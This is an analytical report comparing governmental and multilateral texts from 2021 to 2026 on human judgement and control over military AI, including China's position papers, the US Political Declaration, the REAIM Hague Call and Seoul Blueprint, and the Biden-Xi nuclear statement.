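# Human judgement in AI-supported decisions on force: what governments and multilateral forums have agreed, 2021 to 2026

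## Which decisions the documents cover, and the words they use

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets, guide drones and shoot down incoming missiles. Since 2021, governments have issued documents on how far people must stay in charge of these uses. China published position papers in 2021 and 2023, and the United States launched a Political Declaration in 2023. Governments also met at three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña. The Seoul summit, in 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action. The UN General Assembly has adopted resolutions on military AI. In Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, have argued about autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Their work led to a text in September 2026.

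These documents share terms that can refer to very different decisions. "Human control", for example, might mean a soldier calling off a drone strike or a president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, so it helps to identify which decision each sentence is about.

### Going to war, choosing targets, using nuclear weapons

A state resorts to force when it starts an armed conflict or joins one. Under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, states may not threaten or use force against each other. The Charter allows two exceptions: force that the Security Council authorises, and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. States disagree about whether, and how soon, a government may act against an attack that has not yet begun. A head of government and a few ministers usually make the decision to resort to force, and in some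 countries parliament takes part. AI contributes to the intelligence they receive, such as an estimate that a neighbour is preparing to invade.

Once fighting begins, international humanitarian law (IHL) governs how both sides conduct it, regardless of who was in the right at the start. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Officers and operators make these decisions, sometimes in great numbers, and each depends on the circumstances. The British non-profit Article 36 pointed out in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) that the same object may be a lawful target at one time and place and a civilian object, immune from attack, at another.

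The use of nuclear weapons falls under both bodies of law, since a state that launches one uses force and carries out an attack. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that nuclear use would generally violate IHL, but it could not decide whether such use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The time available also sets this decision apart, because an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour and one from a nearby submarine arrives sooner. Within that time, a warning has to pass through nuclear command, control and communications (the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack and carry an order to launch).

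Most of the detailed negotiation has been about targeting. The CCW talks centre on IHL, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The wider debate tends to have a similar focus. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) warn that AI could speed up decisions and so lead to miscalculation and unintended escalation. Those dangers bear on whether a war starts, but the study singles out IHL and human rights law, neither of which settles whether a state may go to war.

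### Software that recommends and weapons that select

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Even a simple weapon can meet this definition. Article 36 used the example of a sensor-fused munition. A commander fires it at an area, its sensors search there for something like the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first object that matches. The commander chooses the area but not the specific object struck, which might be a tractor or a school bus.

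A decision-support system gathers, ranks or recommends, and a person then decides. It may have no physical connection to a weapon, which can put it outside the rules. The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". On its face, that excludes a program that gives an officer a list of suggested targets, after which the officer sends a crewed aircraft.

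Some analysts think this line is in the wrong place. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, argues that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system and should be regulated as one. Weapons can also be hard to classify. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some can already operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. The same hardware can therefore fall into either category, depending on its users' orders.

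States do not share a definition either. Bruun and colleagues report that India, Japan and Singapore wanted the Geneva talks to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, partly to keep guided missiles out. Most other states held that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could narrow the talks too far.

With decision support, a person always makes the final choice, at least formally, but may not exercise any judgement in making it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and military work could easily encourage it. If the software has been right most of the time, checking seems like wasted effort. The operator may be short of time or unable to see the data behind a recommendation, and overruling the machine may take more explaining than agreeing with it.

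The most cited recent case is Israel's Lavender system, which generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in the first phase of the Gaza war. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani relay accounts that operators spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a strike, with a reported error rate of 10 per cent. At that pace, one officer could approve strikes on 180 people in an hour, about 18 of them wrongly. These figures are second-hand, and Mako and Al-Thani acknowledge that Israel's systems and rules of engagement differed markedly from American doctrine. If the accounts are even roughly right, a person approved every strike but in many cases contributed almost nothing to the decision.

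The failure can also have causes other than volume. Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* (2018) summarises a discussion at that April's CCW meeting, where a speaker named Lewis described an operator who mistook an oncoming aircraft for a hostile one, attacked it and killed the pilot. Lewis blamed people misreading data that machines had gathered and then acting on it. Cases like these show that the failure happens, but not how often.

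### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American standard dates from the first version of the Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept the phrase when it reissued the directive in January 2023. The think tank CNAS (2023) observed that changing the phrase would have been very significant, because it has been central to the US position at the United Nations.

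The rule is about design. Weapons have to leave room for judgement, but the phrase does not require a person to approve each strike. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the CCW, the United States described the rule as a deliberate decision to permit weapons that make targeting "decisions". It called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of human judgement differs between weapons, settings and even functions within one weapon. It gave the example of the Phalanx, a close-in defence gun that hits incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, and argued that less human involvement may be better in that case.

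Much of the practical effect of the Department of Defense directive comes from the requirements around the phrase. The directive calls for realistic testing and for controls that trained operators can readily understand. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request more input. New autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before development and from three before fielding. Some categories are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vessels against incoming fire.

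All this binds only one department. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic objected in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that the directive does not cover police, border forces or the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone operations. A president can also order the directive to be rewritten. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. The memorandum covers "controllable" systems and the chain of command at length but does not contain the words "human judgment".

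### "Meaningful human control"

The rival phrase, "meaningful human control", came from campaigners. *Killer Robots*, an early critique of British policy by the campaign group Article 36, argued for a positive duty in international law to keep individual attacks under such control. The group, which helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, then put the idea to CCW delegates in a November 2013 memo.

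That memo has the clearest account of what the phrase requires. A person who presses a "fire" button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, does not have meaningful control, even though a human is "in the loop". Article 36 looked instead at the size of the area in which a weapon operates by itself, and for how long. If the target area is small and fixed and the time short, a commander can be expected to know what else is there, weigh the risk to civilians and cancel the attack if necessary. The commander knows less about what else is there as the area or the time increases.

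Roff and Moyes (2021), in *Meaningful Human Control*, treat "meaningful" mainly as a signal that governments still have to define the concept together. As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* noted that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they meant control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack.

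The United States used nearly the same example of an operator pressing a button to argue against the term "control". It wrote in 2018 that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little if any judgement when "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes the weapon recommends. Losing control can also serve human purposes, as with a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and hands it back to the pilot once the danger has passed.

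Both camps therefore consider it inadequate for a person merely to press a button. In the American argument, "control" means something close to operating the machine by hand, whereas Article 36 had already used "meaningful" to include knowledge and context. If the disagreement were only about vocabulary, a competent drafter could settle it quickly.

The harder disagreement is over who sets the standard and whether the law requires it. The word "appropriate" lets each military decide how much human judgement each system needs. A treaty rule on meaningful human control would set a standard that other states could hold that military to. The Lieber Institute article gives the American case against such a rule: IHL already requires human judgement in distinction, proportionality and precautions, a fixed threshold would hamper forces whose adversaries did not observe one, and people would still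 be accountable without it. In March 2026 the US delegation in Geneva rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

More than 70 states backed a binding standard of human control at the same session. They presumably objected to the American wording because a military that decides for itself how much judgement is appropriate could decide that twenty seconds is enough. The Gaza accounts lend some support to that worry, but a treaty would have the same problem unless it defined what "meaningful" control requires of an officer with a long list of targets and little time.

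The chair of the CCW talks proposed "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a compromise. Most states endorsed the term in 2025, according to Bruun and colleagues, but disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross held that IHL already implicitly requires such control and judgement. The United States regarded them as useful guidance on complying with the law.

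### How much each kind of document weighs

A national position paper states how one government reads the law and what it would like others to accept. It creates no duties for other states, and the government can revise it. States that endorse a declaration make a political promise. A state that breaks the promise may lose other states' trust, but it breaches no legal duty. General Assembly resolutions on military matters are recommendations to states, although the Assembly can instruct UN staff to hold meetings or write reports. A recorded vote on a resolution also makes each government's position public. A treaty legally binds the states that join it.

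Governments consider substance when they choose among these forms. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note from the American Society of International Law, says non-binding texts appeal to the US government because they leave militaries flexible and imply that existing law is adequate. A clear majority of states in the autonomous-weapons talks preferred a binding instrument, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a few opponents can block one. The General Assembly can vote, which is partly why it appeals to governments that want to move faster.

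### A warning of attack

Suppose a government has an AI system that combines satellite and radar data with intercepted communications to warn of attack. The system reports a 90 per cent likelihood that a missile attack on the country is under way, and recommends striking the launch sites before more missiles leave. The head of government has ten minutes to decide whether to order the strike.

Ordering the strike is a resort to force, so the first question, under the UN Charter, is whether an armed attack has occurred or a machine has only estimated that one has. IHL governs which sites may be hit and the risk to people living near them. Both bodies of law apply at their most severe if the recommended response is nuclear. The system supports the decision, and nothing is fired until the leader gives the order. Standards for weapon design or for control over individual attacks therefore fit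 the case badly.

The leader is formally in charge throughout, but nobody in the room can recheck the satellite data in ten minutes, and a city could be destroyed if the leader wrongly dismisses the warning. How much judgement the leader can exercise depends largely on arrangements made months earlier, such as whether a second, independent sensor must confirm the warning and whether anyone has told the leader how often the system has been wrong.

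## The first texts, 2021 to 2023: China, the United States and The Hague

### China's position paper of 2021

The earliest of these texts is a Chinese position paper on military AI. Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, submitted it to the CCW review conference in Geneva on 13 December 2021. According to the state news agency Xinhua (2021), Li called it China's first proposal for regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the convention.

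The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), published in an official English version by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has eight paragraphs of recommendations. The paragraph on technological security covers human control. "Relevant weapon systems must be under human control", China wrote, and states must make efforts to ensure "human suspension at any time". Control is therefore required outright, but states need only work towards being able to stop a weapon at any time. The paper does not define control, explain which weapon systems are "relevant", or specify whether a person must control each attack or only the decision to send the weapon out. A commander who launches a swarm of drones and can recall them would probably meet the requirement on most readings.

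In the paragraph on research and development, China called for "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life, taking into account the combat environment and the weapon's characteristics. This is close to the American position, because "necessary" lets each military decide how much human involvement is enough, as "appropriate" does in the Department of Defense directive. China also wanted states to treat humans as the "final subject of responsibility", set up accountability mechanisms and train operators. It did not specify in the paper whether the responsible human would be the operator, the commander or the engineer.

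On strategic stability, China asked countries, "especially major countries", to refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage" and to prevent miscalculation, escalation and damage to the strategic balance. This is the language of nuclear rivalry, but China did not mention nuclear weapons in the paper, or the warning and command systems in which AI could cause a miscalculation.

The paper is the only one of the texts from these years that explicitly mentions going to war. It says military AI shall "never be used as a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony". This restricts the purposes for which a state may use AI, but not the role of AI in the decision to go to war. A government that strikes first because it trusts a false warning from an AI system will believe it is defending itself, and so will not think the restriction applies.

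The Next Web's *China’s new AI policy doesn’t prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) dismissed China's paper as "gibberish". That is harsh, but the headline is right, because the paper prohibits no type of weapon and treats "advanced weapon systems" as a normal part of national defence. The Indian think tank Takshashila Institution concluded in *Behind Beijng’s proposal to regulate military applications of AI* that Beijing wanted to look like a responsible international player. Beijing may also have had a commercial interest. The last paragraph of China's paper objects to "drawing ideological lines" and to "man-made barriers" in science and technology, which presumably refers to Western limits on technology exports.

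### One military sentence in the Global AI Governance Initiative

President Xi Jinping announced China's next text, the Global AI Governance Initiative, at the Belt and Road Forum in October 2023. China's Permanent Mission to the UN then sent it to the Secretary-General with the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains eleven paragraphs of proposals but only one sentence on military AI. It calls on all countries, especially major ones, to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to developing and using the technology. That sentence ends a paragraph about shared values and misuse by terrorists. The rest of the document covers topics such as privacy, discrimination, climate change, open-source software and supply chains.

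China addressed the Initiative's words "always remains under human control" to research and development entities, in a passage on testing where it also asks for explainable systems and accurate data. The words are easy to mistake for a military commitment. None of the 2021 language on suspending weapons, final responsibility or starting wars reappears in the Initiative. But China had not abandoned that language, as its Ministry of Foreign Affairs still cites the 2021 paper in a later statement for China's views on military AI. The 2021 paper therefore remains the better guide to those views.

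### Two versions of the US Political Declaration

The United States announced its Political Declaration on 16 February 2023, the second day of the first REAIM summit in The Hague. No other government had yet endorsed it. The United States then negotiated the wording with other states and issued a revised version in November.

The table compares them clause by clause. The February practices come from the notes to *The law and the U.S.’ new declaration on military uses of AI* (2023), a post on Duke University's Lawfire blog. The November measures come from the copy of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) in AGORA, a policy archive.

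| Subject | February 2023: 12 practices | November 2023: 10 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Law | "Effective steps", such as legal reviews, so that states use military AI only in line with their obligations | "Appropriate steps", without "only"; states should also consider using AI to protect civilians better |
| Nuclear decisions | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing or executing a decision on nuclear use | No equivalent |
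| Senior review | Senior officials oversee the development and deployment of all high-consequence applications | Officials oversee them "effectively and appropriately"; no "all" |
| Principles | States adopt, publish and implement principles for their militaries | Militaries adopt and implement the Declaration's own principles |
| Care and judgement | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
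| Unintended bias | "Deliberate steps" to minimise it | "Proactive steps" to minimise it |
| Auditing | Auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation | These must also be transparent to the state's own defence personnel |
| Training | Personnel understand a system well enough to make "context-informed judgments" | The same, and training should also reduce the risk of automation bias |
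| Defined uses | Explicit, well-defined uses, with engineering to match | The same |
| Testing | Rigorous testing throughout a system's life; monitoring of systems that keep learning | Nearly the same; monitoring is one possible method |
| Failures | Designers build in the ability to detect unintended consequences and to deactivate a system | "Appropriate safeguards", with detection and deactivation as examples |
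| Further talks | Continued discussions, including on exports of military AI | Among the closing undertakings, without exports |

The number of measures fell from twelve to ten because the nuclear clause was removed and the clause on further talks moved to the closing undertakings, alongside promises to implement the measures and to make the commitment public. In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), Michael Depp of CNAS mistakenly wrote that the states had dropped their commitment to keep talking.

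Depp attributed most of the edits to haggling over individual words, and thought that all of them, except the nuclear deletion, were improvements or very minor. Several do strengthen the text, such as the additions on transparency and automation bias, but others loosen it. A state can more easily defend its steps as "appropriate" than as "effective". The earlier text also said designers should build in the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, while the later text lists this ability as one example of a safeguard.

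### The nuclear clause

The February clause reused language from a 2022 working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*). It called for "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. Because it included "informing", the clause on a natural reading covered software that interprets satellite data and warns of an attack, as well as the order to launch.

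The Lawfire post called the drafting odd. If the list requires human control only for nuclear decisions, a lawyer could infer that other weapons don't need it. Deleting the clause removed that implication, but also the only mention of human control over a particular kind of decision.

Su and colleagues report that Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins explained the deletion at the November launch by saying that consultations with allies had shown the subject needed "much more discussion". Depp gives a more specific reason, which is that many governments without nuclear weapons were reluctant to agree on how to constrain them because doing so would seem to legitimise the weapons. He doesn't name these governments, but the two accounts are consistent.

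Deleting the clause probably made less difference than it seems. The only nuclear-armed states on the list of endorsers that Washington published on 13 November were the United States, Britain and France, and all three had made the same promise in 2022. The clause would have mattered more if China, Russia, India, Pakistan or Israel had accepted it, but none of them endorsed the Declaration that month. Depp proposed taking it to the regular meetings of the five permanent members of the Security Council instead. States restored the clause in the Blueprint they endorsed in Seoul in 2024.

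### What happened to "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The February text took this phrase from the American directive on autonomous weapons and applied it to every military use of AI. The November text kept the requirement that relevant personnel exercise "appropriate care" but dropped the words that tied that care to human judgement.

Nobody closely involved seems to have explained why the Declaration dropped the most recognisable phrase in American policy. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official who worked on the Declaration, and the Army lawyer Chris Jenks published a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). It justifies even minor word choices, such as "unintended" and "minimize", but gives no reason for dropping the phrase. Depp does not mention the change.

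One possible reason is that the phrase was tied to a dispute in Geneva, where it was the American alternative to "human control". Some states that Washington wanted as endorsers, including Austria, were pressing for binding rules there. Leaving out both phrases let them sign without taking a side, and the closing undertakings include a promise not to prejudice discussions in other forums. This is a guess, but it would explain why the United States gave up wording it had defended for a decade.

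The clause on training still refers to judgement. Personnel who use or approve the use of military AI should understand it well enough to make "appropriate context-informed judgments on the use of those systems". Steene and Jenks take this to mean that operators and commanders must make such judgements. The wording is weaker than that, since it covers training people for judgement but not giving them the opportunity to exercise it. A military could train its officers well in the limits of its targeting software and still give them only twenty seconds per target.

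Steene and Jenks also expect a better understanding of the system to reduce automation bias. It may well help, but training does not give an officer more time.

Both preambles call for accountability, including through use "within a responsible human chain of command and control". That wording identifies who answers for an operation, but a general can be accountable for strikes that nobody under their command examined properly. The provision on senior review changed only slightly, as the table shows. Steene and Jenks note that the provision applies to development and deployment, not use, and give the reviews in Directive 3000.09 as an example. Senior officials would therefore approve a targeting program before it went into service but would not have to review how officers used it afterwards.

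The Declaration is much broader in scope than the directive. Its term "military AI capabilities" includes decision-support systems, according to Steene and Jenks, as well as intelligence, payroll and recruitment software. It therefore covers a program that only produces target lists, which the directive seems to leave out. But because its clauses have to suit both payroll software and missiles, they can't be very exact about either.

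### Who endorsed the Declaration

The United States had announced no endorsers of the Declaration by 30 October 2023, when the American Society of International Law published its note on it. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group in London two days later. Steene and Jenks put the total at 32 states, while Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, gives 31, probably because only one figure includes the United States.

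On 13 November 2023 the U.S. State Department named 45 states besides the United States. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) gives a total of 47 by 22 November. The total reached 54 by March 2024 and 58 by November 2024.

More than half of the endorsers were European, though Kahn notes that they came from all five of the UN's regional groups. They included Singapore, Malawi, Libya and Morocco. China had not joined, and Depp pointed out in March 2024 that Norway and the Philippines, both close American partners, had not yet joined either.

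The State Department hosted the endorsing states' first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024. It drew 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. The United States later suspended its work on the Declaration.

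### The Hague Call to Action, and whether China endorsed it

The summit where the United States unveiled its Declaration also produced a joint Call to Action. The Netherlands organised the meeting with South Korea, and about 2,000 people attended from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. According to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, 80 states took part in a closed session on the second day, and 57 of them agreed to the Call to Action.

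The main commitment on human involvement in the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) is in paragraph 6. Endorsers note that AI can shape decisions and promise to "work to ensure" that humans "remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when using it. Because this promise concerns responsibility, a state could honour it even if its officers exercised no judgement. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation without reading it is still responsible for the strike. The Call does not use the phrase "human control" or mention nuclear weapons.

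Paragraph 12 of the Call stresses human oversight of AI systems "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". Neither version of the US Declaration mentions shortage of time, which is the main difficulty for an officer with a long list of targets or a leader with ten minutes to respond to a warning. But the Call includes no minimum time for a decision and no request that commanders limit how many targets one person reviews.

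China endorsed the Call, although press accounts conflict. The host, the Government of the Netherlands (2023), published a list of 57 endorsers that includes China. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* and Courthouse News also reported the endorsement at the time. But in a story that Dawn carried in February 2026, Reuters said China was not among the endorsers in The Hague or Seoul. That statement is correct only for Seoul.

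China's endorsement is consistent with its other texts. The Call's provisions are weaker than those China had proposed in 2021, and none of them limits a weapon. At the summit, China recommended working through the UN.

The organisers had not invited Russia. India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not endorse the Call. Israel and Austria did not endorse it either, though Austria endorsed the American Declaration that autumn. Chile, Jordan, Malaysia and Qatar endorsed the Call but were not among the Declaration's endorsers in November.

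### Practical norms or restated law

An official of Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, called the February Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work on a treaty. The campaign also thought the commitments were weak. Steene and Jenks acknowledge that the Declaration neither adds nor changes any legal obligations.

Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of armed conflict quoted in the Lawfire post, worried that if governments listed legal duties as "best practices" in a voluntary text, others might conclude that the duties were voluntary too. States are already legally required to review new weapons, and a commander who brings a destructive AI system into battle must understand how it is likely to behave. Schmitt wanted a caveat that a norm on the list could also reflect binding law. The November preamble partly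 addresses this by adding that military AI "must be in compliance with applicable international law", but the November text still says that states "should" conduct legal reviews.

The post, by contrast, warned the United States against accepting limits that the law does not require and that an adversary might ignore.

Jenkins argued that governments had an obligation to create strong norms while the technology was still changing, Corder reported for the Associated Press from The Hague. The sponsors also argued that a voluntary text could immediately cover intelligence and targeting software, whereas the CCW talks covered only autonomous weapons. CNAS (2023) saw the broad wording as a strength because many countries could easily agree to it.

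Kahn made the fullest case, describing the Declaration as a confidence-building measure like those that helped to prevent war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Her examples include the Washington–Moscow hotline, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and the 1975 agreement to give advance notice of large troop movements. Together, these measures made it less likely that one side would misread the other, though they did not settle the rivalry.

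The comparison also shows where the Declaration is weak. Those measures connected adversaries, and each side could see whether the other was complying, for example by whether the phone worked. Neither China nor Russia joined the Declaration, and its endorsers promise only to release "appropriate information" about what they have done. Depp, who supported the text, conceded that talking only to states that already agree "is simply writing down an existing norm". The Call did include China, but it required so little that nobody could show that a government had broken it.

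The texts partly restate existing law, but they also address practical questions it leaves open. IHL does not specify who should audit training data or approve a targeting program before it enters service, and a defence ministry starting from nothing could use the November measures as a checklist. The measures give much less guidance on how much thought a person must give to a strike, and the revision removed wording on this.

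The Government of the Netherlands' *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (2024) also presents the resolution that the Netherlands and South Korea took to the General Assembly as the result of the Call to Action. A sponsor would naturally see it that way, but the same two governments did run the summit before taking the subject to the UN.

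## 2024: agreement in Seoul and at the United Nations

### The Blueprint for Action

South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain as co-hosts. The summit produced a Blueprint for Action, which 61 states supported, according to the South Korean foreign ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that the Hague summit had been more about shared understanding and that governments were now "getting more towards action" (Lee, in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*).

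Much of the text is less active than that. The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) has 20 numbered paragraphs in three parts, which cover AI's effects on international peace and security, responsible use, and future governance. Paragraph 10 lists testing protocols, national oversight and training programmes, but only as subjects for further discussion. States that endorsed the US Declaration had already agreed that their militaries should test systems and train people.

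Paragraph 9(e), the clause on the use of force, requires "appropriate human involvement" throughout development, deployment and use, including "appropriate measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". It combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control", and the United States accepted both less than a year after dropping "human judgment" from its own Declaration. But the clause uses the qualifier "appropriate" twice, and requiring measures that "relate to" judgement and control is weaker than requiring judgement and control, so a military whose officers approve each strike after twenty seconds could claim to have such measures.

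Paragraph 9(c) is firmer, stating that humans remain responsible and accountable for the use and effects of military AI and that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". In the Hague Call, governments had only promised to work towards this. Like the Call, though, the clause covers who is responsible for a strike but does not specify how carefully anyone must consider it beforehand.

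Endorsers of the Blueprint want personnel to be able to understand, explain, trace and "trust" what the software produces (paragraph 9(f)). Asking for trust is odd in a text that does not mention automation bias. The Blueprint also leaves out the Hague Call's point about people who are short of time.

Its paragraph 4 does cover targeting software, listing "decision-support systems for combat operations" among the applications that could deserve particular attention, along with AI-enabled weapons and cyber operations.

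The Blueprint also goes further than the Hague Call on how wars begin. Paragraph 3 warns of an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict. A government miscalculates if, for example, its software classifies a neighbour's exercise as preparation for an invasion. The threshold falls if leaders expect few of their own soldiers to die in a war fought largely with drones. The paragraph only asks states to recognise these risks, and the remedies elsewhere in the text are general, such as confidence-building measures and exchanges of good practice.

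### "Informing and executing" nuclear decisions

Paragraph 5 restores the nuclear clause that Washington had removed from its Declaration in November 2023. It stresses the need to "maintain human control and involvement" in every action that is "critical to informing and executing" a state's "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

"Maintain" implies that people are in charge now and that states should keep it that way. "Control" means more than "involvement". An analyst who watches an automated warning feed is involved, but has control only with the power to correct or withhold a warning.

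"Informing", as in the February 2023 clause, extends the sentence beyond the launch order to the warnings and options a leader sees. "Executing" covers the steps after the decision, such as transmitting the order and firing the missile. In the earlier example of a leader with ten minutes to respond, the sentence therefore applies to the system that estimated a 90 per cent likelihood of attack. A person would have to control that estimate as well as the response, but the Blueprint does not explain how.

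"Critical" is the loosest word, because each state decides for itself which actions qualify. Software that classifies a flash of heat as a missile launch surely counts if the warning depends on it. A program that sorts intercepted messages for human analysts might or might not count. "Sovereign" leaves the decision to each state, and the sentence gives no one else a way to check it. "Concerning" is broad enough to include a decision not to use nuclear weapons, or to stop once their use has begun.

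The sentence ends "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which presumably reassured governments that had worried in 2023 about seeming to legitimise the weapons.

The sentence allows a state to use AI anywhere in nuclear command, control and communications, provided that people keep control of the critical actions. Press accounts made it sound like a ban on AI. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) called it a promise to keep nuclear weapons "solely in human control", and quoted it with an ellipsis in place of "informing and executing".

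Toni Erskine and Steven Miller (2026) point out in *Computer says, "war"* that a leader may formally remain in the loop while merely endorsing a computer's output. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and if each used its own AI systems, a president could receive conflicting machine-generated assessments during a crisis.

### Who endorsed the Blueprint, and China's silence

Participants came from 96 countries, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korea Herald story. Reuters counted roughly 30 states that sent a government representative but did not back the text.

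Four of the nine nuclear-armed states endorsed the Seoul agreement. The United States, Britain and France had already made the nuclear promise in 2022, so only Pakistan was new to it. India and Israel attended without endorsing the agreement, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024). The organisers again did not invite Russia.

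China sent a delegation and took part in the ministerial session but did not endorse the summit's outcome document, and it has given no public reason. When a Chinese broadcaster asked about the summit the next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning listed China's principles, including a "prudent and responsible attitude" and multilateralism, and said other parties had received them well (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). Fox News (2024) noted that Mao did not explain the decision.

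China's objection was probably not to the warnings about war. The Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) reported that China's chief delegate, Ma Shengkun, told the summit that countries should avoid misperception, miscalculation and an arms race, a position close to paragraph 3.

The Asia Pacific Foundation offers two other explanations: Beijing wanted to remain free to compete with the United States in military AI, and it preferred UN-led talks to a process it saw as Western. The sentence on nuclear weapons may also have been an obstacle. GZERO noted that the White House had already disclosed that China had refused to limit nuclear decisions to humans. These are outsiders' inferences, and the first is somewhat unconvincing because the text limits so little.

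### Biden and Xi in Lima

Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping of China and Joe Biden of the United States met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The wording after "need" is identical in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The two governments issued separate accounts of the meeting and no joint document.

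The Lima sentence is much narrower than the Blueprint's because it covers "the decision" but not the actions that inform or execute it. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president, believing the report, orders a launch. The Lima commitment has arguably held because a human made the decision, whereas the Blueprint would also have required human control over the warning. One could reasonably argue that nobody really controls a decision based on a report they cannot check, but neither government has said that it reads the sentence this way.

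The gap on execution also matters because a government could, in peacetime, switch on a system that would retaliate automatically if its leaders were killed, and then claim that a person had made the decision when they switched it on. That claim would be harder to reconcile with the Blueprint, because no human would control the launch itself.

China agreed to the shorter sentence, though it had not agreed to any of the earlier nuclear wording. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made the statement. He saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, and described the sentence as a basic principle to build on (the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024)). When reporters asked whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul, Sullivan would not speak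 for the Chinese and said only that the agreement had not existed at the presidents' previous summit, in November 2023. China may have found the narrower wording easier to accept, or preferred to make the commitment directly to Washington. Sullivan had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry the agreement forward.

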